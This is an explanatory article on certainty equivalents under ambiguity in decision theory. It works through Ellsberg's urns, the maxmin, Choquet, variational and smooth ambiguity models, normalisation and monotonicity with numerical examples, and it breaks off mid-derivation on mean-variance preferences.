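# Certainty equivalents under ambiguity: normalisation, monotonicity and quasiconcavity

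## Prospects with unknown probabilities and their sure equivalents

In decision theory, a certainty equivalent of an uncertain prospect is a sure consequence that a person finds as good as the prospect. If someone is indifferent between a raffle ticket and $30, then $30 is their certainty equivalent for the ticket. The idea is simplest when the person knows the odds, but often they have too little information to settle on any. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, and use the word risk for prospects whose probabilities the person knows. A certainty equivalent functional is a rule that assigns a sure value to every prospect in some large class, including ambiguous ones. Its mathematical properties, such as whether the value can fall when a payoff rises, are claims about how the person deals with ambiguity.

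### Ellsberg's urns

The standard example is a pair of urns that Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Each urn contains 100 balls, each red or black. One holds 50 of each colour. The other could hold anything from 0 to 100 red balls, and the person betting has no information about the ratio. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour comes out.

Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. Ellsberg then asked from which urn they would rather draw when betting on red, and from which when betting on black. The majority chose the known urn both times, and a small minority chose the unknown urn both times. (He gathered these answers by informal questioning, not in an experiment.)

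No single probability can account for the majority's answers. A person who wants the better chance at the same prize, and who prefers the known urn for both red and black, must think each colour less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown urn. But the two probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot both be below a half. The minority's answers would require both to be above a half, which is also impossible.

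Ellsberg attributed the difference to the quality of the person's information, which depends on its amount, its reliability and whether the evidence agrees. Showing people one red and one black ball from the unknown urn barely changed the pattern of choices. The economist Frank Knight had earlier imagined much the same comparison, and thought the less informed bettor would have to act as though the chances were equal. Ellsberg's respondents did not feel bound to do so. Some of them, including Leonard Savage, kept to their choices after reflecting on the axioms those choices violate, which Savage had written.

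A second example uses one urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". This reversal violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires the ranking to stay the same when the only change is that yellow now wins in both bets.

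Ellsberg also noticed that the preference for the known urn has a limit. Many people would still choose it when it held only 49 red balls and 51 black ones, but they switch at some point if its odds keep getting worse. The switching point measures what the ambiguous bet is worth to them. Someone who becomes indifferent when the known urn holds 40 red balls values the bet on the unknown urn as much as a 40 per cent chance of the prize.

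### Acts, lotteries and utility profiles

Most of the literature uses a setting that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed in 1963. It begins with a set S of states of the world, each of which is one way the uncertainty could turn out. For one draw from the unknown urn, the states are red and black. An act is a prospect that assigns a consequence to each state.

Anscombe and Aumann let the consequences of an act be lotteries with known probabilities. First a state occurs, and the person may have no probability for it. Then the lottery assigned to that state determines the prize. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state, so it involves no ambiguity, and this literature calls its consequence "sure" for that reason. A 40 per cent chance of $100 is therefore a sure consequence, as is the bet on the known urn.

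Because lotteries can be averaged, acts can be too. The mixture of acts f and g with weight α on f averages their lotteries separately in each state s:

(αf + (1 − α)g)(s) = αf(s) + (1 − α)g(s)

An equal mixture of the bet on red and the bet on black gives an even chance of the prize whichever colour is drawn, because one bet wins and the other loses. Mixing the two ambiguous bets therefore produces a constant act, and this is the kind of hedging that quasiconcavity concerns.

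The person ranks lotteries by expected utility, so the utility function u is affine, meaning that u(αx + (1 − α)y) = αu(x) + (1 − α)u(y) for any lotteries x and y. Let the $100 prize have utility 100 and winning nothing have utility 0. A 40 per cent chance of the prize then has utility 40 and an even chance has utility 50, however much the person dislikes risk. Risk aversion instead affects the utility of intermediate sums of money, so a risk-averse person might give $50 for certain a utility of 65. Measuring payoffs in utility units leaves only the attitude to ambiguity to study.

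The payoff range K is the interval of utility levels that consequences can reach. If nothing is better than the prize or worse than winning nothing, K runs from 0 to 100. Some theorems depend on whether K is bounded, because operations such as adding 30 to every payoff may give values outside K. The utility profile of an act f is the function a that gives its utility in each state, a(s) = u(f(s)). For the bet on red from the unknown urn, a is 100 in the red state and 0 in the black state, written (100, 0).

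This setting assumes that the state resolves before the lottery. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out that the order makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility, but that fixing it excludes some plausible choices by people averse to ambiguity. In their model the lottery resolves first, and aversion to ambiguity is a dislike of randomising unambiguous acts on ambiguous events.

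### The functional and its four properties

A certainty equivalent of an act f is a consequence x such that the person is indifferent between f and getting x in every state. Cerreia-Vioglio, Ghirardato and colleagues (2011), in *Rational preferences under ambiguity*, show that every act has one if preferences are complete, transitive and monotone, satisfy expected utility over lotteries, and meet a continuity condition named after Archimedes. They call these MBA preferences, for monotonic, Bernoullian and Archimedean. An act can have several certainty equivalents (different lotteries may be equally good), but all of them have the same utility. That utility is the value of the functional I:

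I(a) = u(x), where a is the utility profile of f and x is a certainty equivalent of f

For the person who switches urns at 40 red balls, I(100, 0) = 40. This number depends on the utility scale, just as a temperature reading depends on whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Four properties of I will matter most. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, define all four for any interval K, bounded or not:

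- I is normalised if it gives every sure payoff its own value, so that I(k) = k for each k in K.
- I is monotone if a profile that is at least as high as another in every state never gets a lower value.
- I is strictly monotone if, in addition, a profile that is also higher in at least one state gets a higher value.
- I is quasiconcave if a mixture of two profiles is worth at least as much as the worse of the two.

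### Where the idea comes from

The idea of replacing a list of numbers with one equivalent number is older than any theory of ambiguity. Marichal (1998), in *On an axiomatization of the quasi-arithmetic mean values without the symmetry axiom*, reports that Oscar Chisini used it to define a mean in 1929. Given a quantity that depends on several numbers, such as their sum or product, the mean is the number that could replace each of them without changing that quantity. A certainty equivalent is defined in the same way, with a person's preference in place of the quantity.

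Bruno de Finetti objected in 1931 that Chisini's definition was too loose, since such a "mean" need not lie between the smallest and the largest of the numbers. Ricci had published a related example in 1915, a function of two numbers equal to twice the second minus the first. It returns the common value when the two are equal, but turns 0 and 100 into 200. It is normalised but not monotone. For means that never fall when an entry rises, returning the common value is equivalent to staying between the extremes.

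Andrei Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo, working independently, had in 1930 asked for more. Their means are continuous, ignore the order of the entries, rise strictly in each entry, and return x when every entry is x. They also stay the same when one replaces some of the entries by the mean of those entries. Kolmogorov and Nagumo proved that the means with these properties are exactly those of the form

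M(x₁, …, xₙ) = φ⁻¹[(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)) / n]

for some continuous, strictly monotonic function φ. Two of their conditions are normalisation and strict monotonicity under other names. De Finetti extended the theorem, and Muliere and Parmigiani (1993), in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, relate both results to the expected utility theories of Frank Ramsey and of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

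The formula above weights every entry equally, and expected utility weights payoffs by probabilities, but the unknown urn gives no basis for either set of weights. David Schmeidler addressed this problem in the early 1980s with an example about coins, as Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) recount in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*. A coin that has landed heads in about half of many tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed may both seem to have a one-half chance of heads. But the evidence behind the two judgements is very different, and it would be natural to prefer betting on the tested coin.

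Schmeidler saw two ways to accommodate that preference. One was to let the weights on events be non-additive, and the other was to replace the single probability with a set of probabilities. He drafted the first theory in 1982 and published it as *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). He developed the second with his student Itzhak Gilboa in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), and it also appeared in a journal in 1989.

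Wakker (1989), in *Continuous subjective expected utility*, observes that because Schmeidler had lotteries, he could use certainty equivalents to obtain a function representing preferences immediately, and then only had to find its form. Gilboa and Schmeidler likewise match each act with an equally good constant act and assign the resulting number to the act's utility profile.

### Seven rules for one bet

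The rules below are the main proposals for the form of I. The running example is the bet on red from the unknown urn, with profile (100, 0). A prior p is a probability distribution over the states, and Eₚ[a] is the expected value of the profile a under p, the sum of p(s)a(s) over all states s.

Expected utility uses one prior:

I(a) = Eₚ[a]

A person who treats the colours alike gives red a probability of 0.5, so the bet on red is worth 50, the same as on the known urn. Changing the prior does not help to explain Ellsberg's majority, because lowering the value of the bet on red raises the value of the bet on black by the same amount.

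Maxmin expected utility, the rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, uses a closed and convex set C of priors and takes the lowest expected value among them:

I(a) = min Eₚ[a], over all p in C

In their account, the person has too little information to form a single prior, so they consider a set of priors. They look at the worst case because they dislike uncertainty. Suppose that C contains every prior that gives red a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst prior for the bet on red gives red a probability of 0.4, so the bet is worth 40. The worst prior for the bet on black gives red 0.6 and black 0.4, so that bet is also worth 40. Both values are below 50, as the majority's choices require. The rule also handles the urn with three colours. If C contains every prior that gives red one third, the bets on red and on black are worth 33.3 and 0, while "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" are worth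 33.3 and 66.7.

Ellsberg had proposed a milder rule in 1961, a weighted average of the expected value under the person's best estimate and the lowest expected value that still seems reasonable. With a best estimate of 0.5, the same range of priors and a weight of one quarter on the estimate, the bet is worth 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 40 = 42.5. This rule is equivalent to maxmin with a smaller set of priors, from 0.425 to 0.575.

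The maxmax rule takes the highest expected value instead:

I(a) = max Eₚ[a], over all p in C

It values the bet on red at 60, and the bet on black at 60 as well, which fits the minority who prefer the unknown urn. The α-maxmin rule lies between the two, with weight α on the minimum:

I(a) = α min Eₚ[a] + (1 − α) max Eₚ[a], both over all p in C

With α = 0.75 the bet is worth 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that any MBA preference can be written in α-maxmin form, with a set of priors derived from the preference itself, if α may vary from one profile to another. Fixing a single α gives a much narrower theory.

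Choquet expected utility is Schmeidler's rule with weights that need not add up. A capacity v assigns a weight to each event. It gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and never gives an event less weight than a part of that event, but the weights of two separate events need not sum to the weight of their union. To compute the value, number the states from the highest payoff to the lowest:

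I(a) = a(sₙ) + the sum, for i from 1 to n − 1, of [a(sᵢ) − a(sᵢ₊₁)] × v({s₁, …, sᵢ})

The calculation starts from the lowest payoff, which the person gets in any case. It then adds each increase to the next higher payoff, multiplied by the weight of the event in which the person gets at least that higher payoff. If red and black each have weight 0.4, the bet in the running example is worth 0 + 100 × 0.4 = 40. The two weights sum to 0.8, and the 0.2 by which they fall short of 1 is a measure of the ambiguity.

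Maxmin also gave 40 because the capacity is convex, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that when the capacity is convex, the Choquet value equals the minimum expected value over the priors that assign each event at least its weight. Here each colour has a weight of 0.4, so those priors are exactly the ones from 0.4 to 0.6. The two theories differ in general, because some sets of priors correspond to no convex capacity, and a capacity that is not convex gives values that no maxmin rule can reproduce.

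The variational rule, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, drops the sharp boundary around C. Every prior is a candidate, but each carries a cost c(p), which is never negative and is zero for at least one prior:

I(a) = min { Eₚ[a] + c(p) }, over all priors p

Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero for priors in C and infinite for all others. A common choice is the entropy penalty that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used in their multiplier model. The person has a reference prior q, and the penalty on p is λ times the relative entropy of p with respect to q, which is the sum of p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)] over all states s. The penalty is zero at p = q and grows as p moves away from q.

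Let λ be 100 and let q give red a probability of 0.5. The sum of the expected value and the penalty is 50 + 0 = 50 when the probability of red is 0.5, and 40 + 2.0 = 42.0 when it is 0.4. The sum is lowest at a probability of about 0.27, where it is 26.9 + 11.1 = 38.0. The minimum also equals −λ ln[Σ q(s) exp(−a(s)/λ)], which here is −100 ln[(e⁻¹ + 1)/2] ≈ 38.0. This is the exponential Kolmogorov–Nagumo mean of the payoffs 100 and 0. A larger λ increases the penalty for moving away from q and brings the value closer to 50.

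The last rule is the smooth ambiguity model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, from 2005. Here the person does attach weights μ(p) to the candidate priors, but does not simply average the expected values:

I(a) = φ⁻¹[Σ μ(p) φ(Eₚ[a])], summed over the candidate priors p

The function φ is increasing, and where it is concave, a low expected value under one prior reduces the sure equivalent more than an equally large gain under another prior raises it. Let φ be the square root, with equal weight on the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The expected values are 40 and 60, the average of their square roots is about 7.035, and squaring that gives a sure equivalent of about 49.5. A linear φ would give 50. The formula is again a Kolmogorov–Nagumo mean, but of expected values rather than payoffs.

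| Rule | What it uses for the bet on red | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Known even urn, for comparison | 50 red balls in 100 | 50 |
| Expected utility | one prior, 0.5 | 50 |
| Maxmin | priors from 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 |
| Maxmax | priors from 0.4 to 0.6 | 60 |
| α-maxmin | the same priors, α = 0.75 | 45 |
| Choquet | weight 0.4 on each colour | 40 |
| Variational, entropy cost | even reference prior, λ = 100 | about 38.0 |
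| Smooth | square root, equal weight on 0.4 and 0.6 | about 49.5 |

Each rule treats red and black alike here, so the bet on black has the same value as the bet on red. Any value below 50 therefore matches the choices of Ellsberg's majority, and five of the seven rules produce one. Choices from his two urns are enough to reject expected utility for these people, but not to distinguish among those five rules. Some rules can give values either above or below 50, depending on their parameters or functions. With α = 0.25 the α-maxmin value is 55, with weight 0.6 on each colour the Choquet value is 60, and with squares in place of square roots the smooth value is about 51.0.

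## Deriving the functional from preferences and normalising it

The seven rules for the bet on red all start from a formula, but an observer sees only a person's choices between acts. To derive the functional I from choices, we start with the person's ranking of acts and look for conditions under which every act has a certainty equivalent.

### The MBA axioms

Write f ≿ g when the person finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g when they find f strictly better, and f ∼ g when they are indifferent. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define an MBA preference by four axioms, in which f, g and h are acts and x, y and z are sure consequences:

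- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, the comparisons are transitive, and the person is not indifferent among all acts.
- Monotonicity: if f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g.
- Risk independence: if x ≻ y, then λx + (1 − λ)z ≻ λy + (1 − λ)z for every weight λ above 0 and up to 1.
- Archimedean continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, then there are weights α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h.

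Risk independence is the central axiom of expected utility, restricted to lotteries. If it also applied to ambiguous acts, it would rule out the majority's choices in Ellsberg's example. Someone indifferent between the bet on red and the bet on black would have to stay indifferent after each was mixed equally with the bet on black. The first mixture gives an even chance of the prize, and the second is the same as the bet on black. The bet on black, which is ambiguous, would then be exactly as good as a bet on the known urn.

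Archimedean continuity excludes acts that are infinitely good or bad compared with others. If f is better than g, it stays better when one mixes in a small enough share of something worse. Likewise, an act worse than g stays worse when one mixes in a small enough share of something better.

Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2009), in *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, use a closely related list of axioms and regard monotonicity as the main substantive one. Simon Grant and Ben Polak have studied a version of their own model without monotonicity. None of the axioms requires or forbids aversion to ambiguity, so people with very different attitudes to ambiguity can satisfy them all. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), for example, applies its results on group decisions to groups whose members have MBA preferences.

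### Why every act has a certainty equivalent

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an act f has a certainty equivalent by bounding f between sure consequences. Each act in their setting has finitely many possible consequences, so f has a best one, x₁, and a worst one, x₀. Monotonicity then implies x₁ ≿ f ≿ x₀. For the bet on red, x₁ is the $100 prize and x₀ is winning nothing.

If f is exactly as good as x₁ or x₀, no further search is needed. Otherwise, we mix the two into a lottery x(α) = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀. In the example, x(α) gives the prize with probability α, like a bet on red from an urn known to hold 100α red balls out of 100. By risk independence, a larger α makes a better lottery.

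Let U be the set of weights α for which x(α) ≻ f, and let L be the set for which f ≻ x(α). Archimedean continuity, applied to x₁ ≻ f ≻ x₀, ensures that both sets contain weights strictly between 0 and 1. Every weight in U is larger than every weight in L. Now let α* be the greatest lower bound of U. If f were not as good as x(α*), one of the two would be better, and either case leads to a contradiction:

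- Suppose x(α*) ≻ f. Then x(α*) ≻ f ≻ x₀, so one can mix a little of x₀ into x(α*) and still have something better than f. The mixture is a lottery with a weight below α*, so U contains a weight below its own lower bound.
- Suppose f ≻ x(α*). Then x₁ ≻ f ≻ x(α*), so one can mix a little of x₁ into x(α*) and still have something worse than f. The new weight belongs to L, so it is a lower bound of U, but it is larger than α*, the greatest lower bound.

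By completeness, the only remaining possibility is f ∼ x(α*). For the person who switches urns at 40 red balls, L contains the weights below 0.4, U contains those above it, and α* is 0.4. An interviewer could find this number by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The person picks the known urn when it holds 50 red balls and the unknown urn when the known one holds 25, so the next question is about 37 or 38.

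### Preferences with no certainty equivalent

Without Archimedean continuity, the argument can fail. Suppose a person ranks acts by the maxmin rule, with priors from 0.4 to 0.6, but breaks ties by the highest expected value. This lexicographic preference is complete, transitive and monotone, and it agrees with expected utility on lotteries.

The bet on red has a lowest expected value of 40 and a highest of 60. Any sure payoff above 40 is better than the bet, and any sure payoff below 40 is worse. A sure payoff of exactly 40 has the same lowest value as the bet, so the highest values decide, and the bet is better because 60 exceeds 40. Therefore no sure payoff is exactly as good as the bet.

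In the proof, α* is again 0.4, and f ≻ x(0.4). But adding any share of the prize to x(0.4), however small, makes it better than the bet, which Archimedean continuity forbids. Now suppose the person looks at the highest expected value first and breaks ties by the lowest. This violates the other half of the axiom, because a sure 60 is better than the bet and every sure payoff below 60 is worse.

No numerical function V can represent the original lexicographic preference either. For every sure payoff k below 100, some ambiguous act is better than k but worse than every sure payoff above k. V would have to assign that act a higher value than V(k), and the intervals between the two values could not overlap for different k. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of k and only countably many rationals.

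A certainty equivalent also requires completeness. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) describes a person who ranks an act at least as high as a sure payoff only if the act's lowest expected value is at least that payoff. They rank the sure payoff at least as high as the act only if it is at least the act's highest expected value. If the prior probability of red ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 in both comparisons, this person prefers the bet on red to a sure 40 and a sure 60 to the bet, but cannot compare the bet with a sure 50. They therefore have a range of possible values for the bet but no certainty equivalent.

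### The representation theorem

For I(a) to be well defined, any two acts with the same profile a must be equally good. Monotonicity guarantees this, because the two acts give equally good lotteries in every state, so each act is at least as good as the other. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) uses a separate axiom for this purpose, under which replacing the lottery in one state with an equally good one leaves the act equally good. The paper also fixes one standard lottery for each level of utility, so that every act has exactly one "canonical" certainty equivalent.

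The functional I is monotone. If one profile is at least as high as another in every state, its act is at least as good, so its certainty equivalent is at least as good. It is also normalised, because a constant act is its own certainty equivalent.

I is also continuous, which means that small enough changes in all payoffs change the value as little as one likes. The bet on red, (100, 0), has a value of 40, so it is better than a sure 39, which is better than a sure 0. By Archimedean continuity, some mixture of the bet with a sure 0 is still better than a sure 39. If (99, 0) is such a mixture, then every profile within 1 of (100, 0) pays at least as much as (99, 0) in both states, so by monotonicity it is also worth more than 39. Mixing the bet with a sure 100 shows in the same way that profiles close enough to (100, 0) are worth less than 41.

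Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine these steps in a theorem. A preference satisfies the four axioms if and only if there are a non-constant affine utility function u and a normalised, monotone and continuous functional I such that

f ≿ g exactly when I(u(f)) ≥ I(u(g))

where u(f) is the utility profile of f. The converse is easier to prove. Numbers are always comparable, so a ranking by I is complete and transitive. It inherits monotonicity from I. On sure consequences it reduces to a ranking by u, because I is normalised, and u is affine, so risk independence holds. Archimedean continuity follows from the continuity of I.

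All seven rules for the bet on red satisfy the theorem's conditions (the smooth rule needs a continuous φ). Any further property of I, such as quasiconcavity, requires a further axiom.

*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023), which deals with choices over time, calls any monotone, normalised functional a certainty equivalent. These two properties are enough to justify the name. As with means, they keep I(a) between the lowest and highest payoffs. Since K is an interval, some consequence therefore has utility exactly I(a).

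### Normalisation as a choice of units

Many models come with a formula V that ranks profiles correctly but gives their values in other units. To convert V into I, find the value φ(k) = V(k) that the formula gives to each sure payoff k, and then invert:

I(a) = φ⁻¹(V(a))

Suppose that V is the expected square root of the payoffs, with an even chance of each colour. The bet on red then has V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A sure payoff k has V = √k, so the inverse is squaring, and the bet is worth 5² = 25. If 5 were itself a utility level, the person would give up the bet for a sure 6, but V(6) is only about 2.4. The smooth rule gave 49.5 with the same function because it applies the square root to expected values, not to payoffs. Fabbri and colleagues use the same inversion in a model with several priors, where they compute φ⁻¹ of the expected φ for each prior and take the highest result.

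Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2012), in *Ambiguity in the small and in the large*, show that V(a) can be converted to a certainty equivalent whenever V is monotone, continuous and strictly higher for higher sure payoffs. Because V is monotone, V(a) lies between the values of the lowest and highest payoffs in a. By continuity, some sure payoff between them has the value V(a), and only one does because V is strictly higher for higher sure payoffs. Researchers therefore need not normalise V before using it. The functionals in the paper may not be normalised, but every act still has a certainty equivalent.

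A formula is normalised if it returns k whenever the payoff is k in every state. Expected utility is normalised because the probabilities sum to one. Maxmin is normalised because a sure k has expected value k under every prior, so the minimum is also k.

A Choquet formula does not give certainty equivalents if the capacity assigns the whole state space a weight of 0.9 instead of the usual 1. The formula's first term is the lowest payoff multiplied by this weight, so a sure 50 gets the value 45. If red has weight 0.4, the bet on red gets the value 40, but its certainty equivalent is about 44.4, because a sure k gets the value 0.9k and the person is indifferent when 0.9k = 40. Dividing all the weights by 0.9 normalises the formula without changing the ranking.

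A variational formula is normalised only if the minimum of its cost function c(p) is zero. For a sure payoff k, the formula gives k plus that minimum. If the minimum is 3, a sure 50 gets 53, and a sure 100 gets 103, which is not the utility of any consequence when K ends at 100. Subtracting 3 from c(p) for every p normalises the formula. Fabbri and colleagues impose a similar condition in a model where each act has a family of cost functions and the most favourable one applies. For a sure consequence, the largest of the minimums of these functions must be zero, although some of the functions may take negative values.

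Converting units cannot fix every failure. For example, if a formula gives the same value to every sure payoff above 60, φ has no inverse there, so no conversion can recover the difference between a sure 70 and a sure 80. The formula ranks the two as equally good, which contradicts the utility function.

Normalisation alone implies nothing about a person's attitude to ambiguity. Maxmin, expected utility and maxmax are all normalised, yet they assign the bet on red values of 40, 50 and 60 respectively. But once u is fixed, only one normalised functional can represent a given preference, because if x is a certainty equivalent of f, any such functional must give f the same value as x, which by normalisation is u(x).

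Without normalisation, every strictly increasing transformation of I, such as its cube, would represent the preference equally well. These transformations preserve monotonicity and quasiconcavity, so one can check both properties directly on V, but they may not preserve translation invariance, so one has to check that on I.

### Changing the utility scale

The choice of u is itself partly arbitrary, because w(x) = cu(x) + d ranks lotteries just as u does, for any numbers c > 0 and d. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the formula for the functional on the new scale:

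I_w(b) = c × I((b − d)/c) + d

The formula converts the profile b to the old units, evaluates it, and converts the result back to the new units. With c = 2 and d = 10, the bet on red becomes (210, 10), and its old value of 40 becomes 90. The new value is still the utility of a 40 per cent chance of the prize, since 0.4 × 210 + 0.6 × 10 = 90.

For maxmin, applying the original rule to the new payoffs gives the right answer, because the worst prior also gives (210, 10) an expected value of 90. This does not work for the expected square root. On the new scale the bet should be worth 2 × 25 + 10 = 60, but squaring the expected square root of 210 and 10 gives about 77.9. The function φ therefore has to change with the scale to represent the same preference. Similarly, the parameter λ in the entropy penalty has to double from 100 to 200, so λ describes a person's attitude only when it is reported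 with the utility scale.

### From utility to money

To express the original value of 40 in dollars, one needs the sum of money m for which u(m) = 40. Such a sum exists if utility rises continuously with money. Let u(m) = 10√m, which gives $100 a utility of 100 and $0 a utility of 0. Then

m = (I(a)/10)²

The bet on red from the unknown urn is worth $16, since 4² = 16. The same bet on the known even urn has a value of 50 and is worth $25, so ambiguity costs this person $9. The average winnings from the known urn are $50, so risk aversion accounts for the other $25 of the difference between $50 and $16. Under the maxmax rule, the ambiguous bet has a value of 60 and is worth $36, so ambiguity adds $11.

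These dollar amounts depend on risk aversion as well as on ambiguity. With u(m) = m, the values 50 and 40 would correspond to $50 and $40, and ambiguity would cost $10. With the square root, a fall in value from 50 to 40 costs $9, but a fall from 90 to 80 costs $17. Two people who would pay different amounts to avoid the unknown urn may therefore have the same functional I and differ only in u.

### Acts with infinitely many consequences

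The existence proof covers simple acts, which have finitely many consequences. If the state is one of two colours, every act is simple. But if the state is the position s between 0 and 1 at which a pointer stops, an act may have a different consequence for every position, and there may be no best or worst consequence.

Ghirardato and Siniscalchi extend the theory to bounded acts. An act is bounded if some available consequence is at least as good as everything the act can yield and some available consequence is at least as bad. In terms of profiles, the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound of the payoffs must both belong to K, so it matters whether K includes its endpoints. Suppose that the payoff is s itself and that the pointer never stops at exactly 0 or 1. The act is bounded if K includes 0 and 1, but not if K leaves them out, because then no consequence is at least as good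 as all of the act's payoffs. One reason to exclude such an act is that a person who values acts by the greatest lower bound of their payoffs would value it at 0, and no consequence has a utility of 0 when K leaves 0 out.

A natural way to value a bounded act is to round its payoffs, which makes it simple, and see where its certainty equivalent goes as the rounding becomes finer. Continuity on simple profiles does not guarantee that this works. Let K run from 0 to 100, let the pointer be equally likely to stop anywhere from 0 to 1, and let r be the profile that pays 100s. For any simple profile a, let A be the largest amount by which a exceeds r in any state (or the limit that such amounts approach), and let B be the largest amount by which it falls short. Either is zero if there is no such state. Consider

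I(a) = [E(a) + A/(A + B)] / 1.01

where E(a) is the expected payoff. No simple profile equals r, so A + B is never zero and I is continuous. Raising payoffs can only raise A and lower B, so I is monotone. A sure k has A = k and B = 100 − k, so its value is (k + k/100)/1.01 = k, and I is normalised. The corresponding preference satisfies all four MBA axioms. Yet when one rounds the payoffs of r up, B is zero and the value approaches 51/1.01, or about 50.5. When one rounds them down, A is zero and the value approaches 50/1.01, or about 49.5. No value for r itself is consistent with both.

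Ghirardato and Siniscalchi exclude such cases with an axiom they call Cauchy continuity. If a sequence of simple acts f₁, f₂, … converges to a bounded act f, and each fₖ has a certainty equivalent xₖ, then the xₖ must converge to some consequence. Convergence of the acts means that the largest difference in utility between fₖ and f in any state shrinks to zero. In the pointer example, alternately rounding up and down gives certainty equivalents that keep jumping between about 50.5 and 49.5, which violates the axiom. The axiom requires the person to rank only the simple acts, not f itself.

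Preferences have a normalised, monotone and continuous I on all bounded profiles if and only if they satisfy Cauchy continuity, weak order, monotonicity, risk independence and a version of Archimedean continuity that mixes only sure consequences. The extension is also unique. If two sequences of simple acts converge to the same act, interleaving them gives a single sequence whose certainty equivalents must converge, so the certainty equivalents of the two original sequences have the same limit.

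Most of the usual models meet this condition. Uniform continuity of I is more than enough, and every monotone and translation invariant functional is uniformly continuous, because its value changes by at most δ when no payoff changes by more than δ. Maxmin, Choquet and variational preferences all have such functionals, and Ghirardato and Siniscalchi show that their framework also includes the smooth model.

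## Checking monotonicity

Every MBA preference has a monotone functional I, because monotonicity is one of the axioms. A researcher who starts from a formula instead has to check whether it is monotone, and some commonly used formulas are not.

Preferences satisfy the monotonicity axiom exactly when I is monotone, meaning that I(a) ≥ I(b) whenever a(s) ≥ b(s) in every state s.

The proof that monotonicity and normalisation keep the value of a profile between its lowest and highest payoffs is short. Call these payoffs m and M. The profile a is at least as high as a sure m in every state and at most as high as a sure M, so

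m = I(m) ≤ I(a) ≤ I(M) = M

The inequalities follow from monotonicity, and the equalities at either end from normalisation.

Monotonicity also implies that acts with the same utility profile are equally good, so I can be a function of profiles alone. Take the risk-averse person for whom $50 has a utility of 65. One act pays $50 if the ball from the unknown urn is red, and the other gives a 65 per cent chance of $100 if it is red. Both pay nothing if it is black. Both acts have the profile (65, 0), so the person must be indifferent between them. This implication is much more controversial than the first.

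Neither result depends on whether the person likes or dislikes ambiguity. For the bet on red, with profile (100, 0), they imply only that the value lies between 0 and 100. A sure 45 is worse than the bet if the ball is red and better if it is black, so monotonicity does not rank the two. Maxmin values the bet at 40 and maxmax at 60. Both rules are monotone because raising a payoff cannot lower the expected value under any prior, and therefore cannot lower the smallest or largest expected value.

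### How to check a formula

With finitely many states, it is enough to check increases in one payoff at a time, because a series of such increases can reach any higher profile. If the formula is differentiable, one can check that no partial derivative is ever negative. For a weighted sum of payoffs, this means no weight is negative. Ricci's function, twice the second number minus the first, is not monotone because its first weight is −1.

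The variational rule is monotone because the penalty on a prior does not depend on the profile, so raising a payoff cannot lower the sum of expected utility and penalty under any prior. The smooth rule is monotone because φ is increasing. α-maxmin is monotone if α is fixed, because a weighted average of monotone functionals is monotone. If α can vary between profiles, monotonicity may fail. Suppose the probability of the first state ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and α, the weight on the lowest expected value, is 0 for (100, 0) and 1 for (101, 0). Then (100, 0) is valued at 60 and (101, 0) at only 40.4, although (101, 0) pays more in the first state and the same in the second.

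A Choquet formula is monotone because a capacity never gives an event less weight than a part of that event. Suppose someone dropped this requirement for the three-colour urn and gave red a weight of 0.4 but "red or yellow" only 0.3. The bet on red would then be worth 40 and the bet on "red or yellow" 30, although the second bet wins whenever the first does.

### Mean minus variance

The best-known failure comes from finance. In the tradition of Harry Markowitz, an investor values a portfolio by its average payoff minus a penalty for variance. Let the penalty be half the variance, and measure payoffs in utility units as before:

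V(a) = E(a) − Var(a)/2

The formula is normalised, since a sure payoff has no variance. With two equally likely states, the profile (0, 10) has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so its value is 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. A sure 0 has a value of 0. The investor therefore prefers a sure 0 to a profile that pays 0 in one state and 10 in the other, which violates monotonicity.

Replacing 10 by x shows where monotonicity fails. The value of (0, x) is x/2 − x²/8, which rises to 0.5 at x = 2, then falls, and is negative when x exceeds 4. It falls because the penalty grows with the square of the payoff, while the mean grows only linearly.

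Rare gains show the problem most clearly. A free ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning 50 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 24.75, so its value under the formula is about −11.9. The chance of winning therefore makes the ticket worth less than having no ticket, which has a value of 0.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, repair the formula. The repair is easiest to understand if we first write the mean-variance value as a minimum. For the profile (0, 10), let q be the weight on the state that pays 10 and 1 − q the weight on the other state, with a cost of 2(q − 0.5)² for departing from even weights. Then

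V(0, 10) = min { 10q + 2(q − 0.5)² }, over all real numbers q

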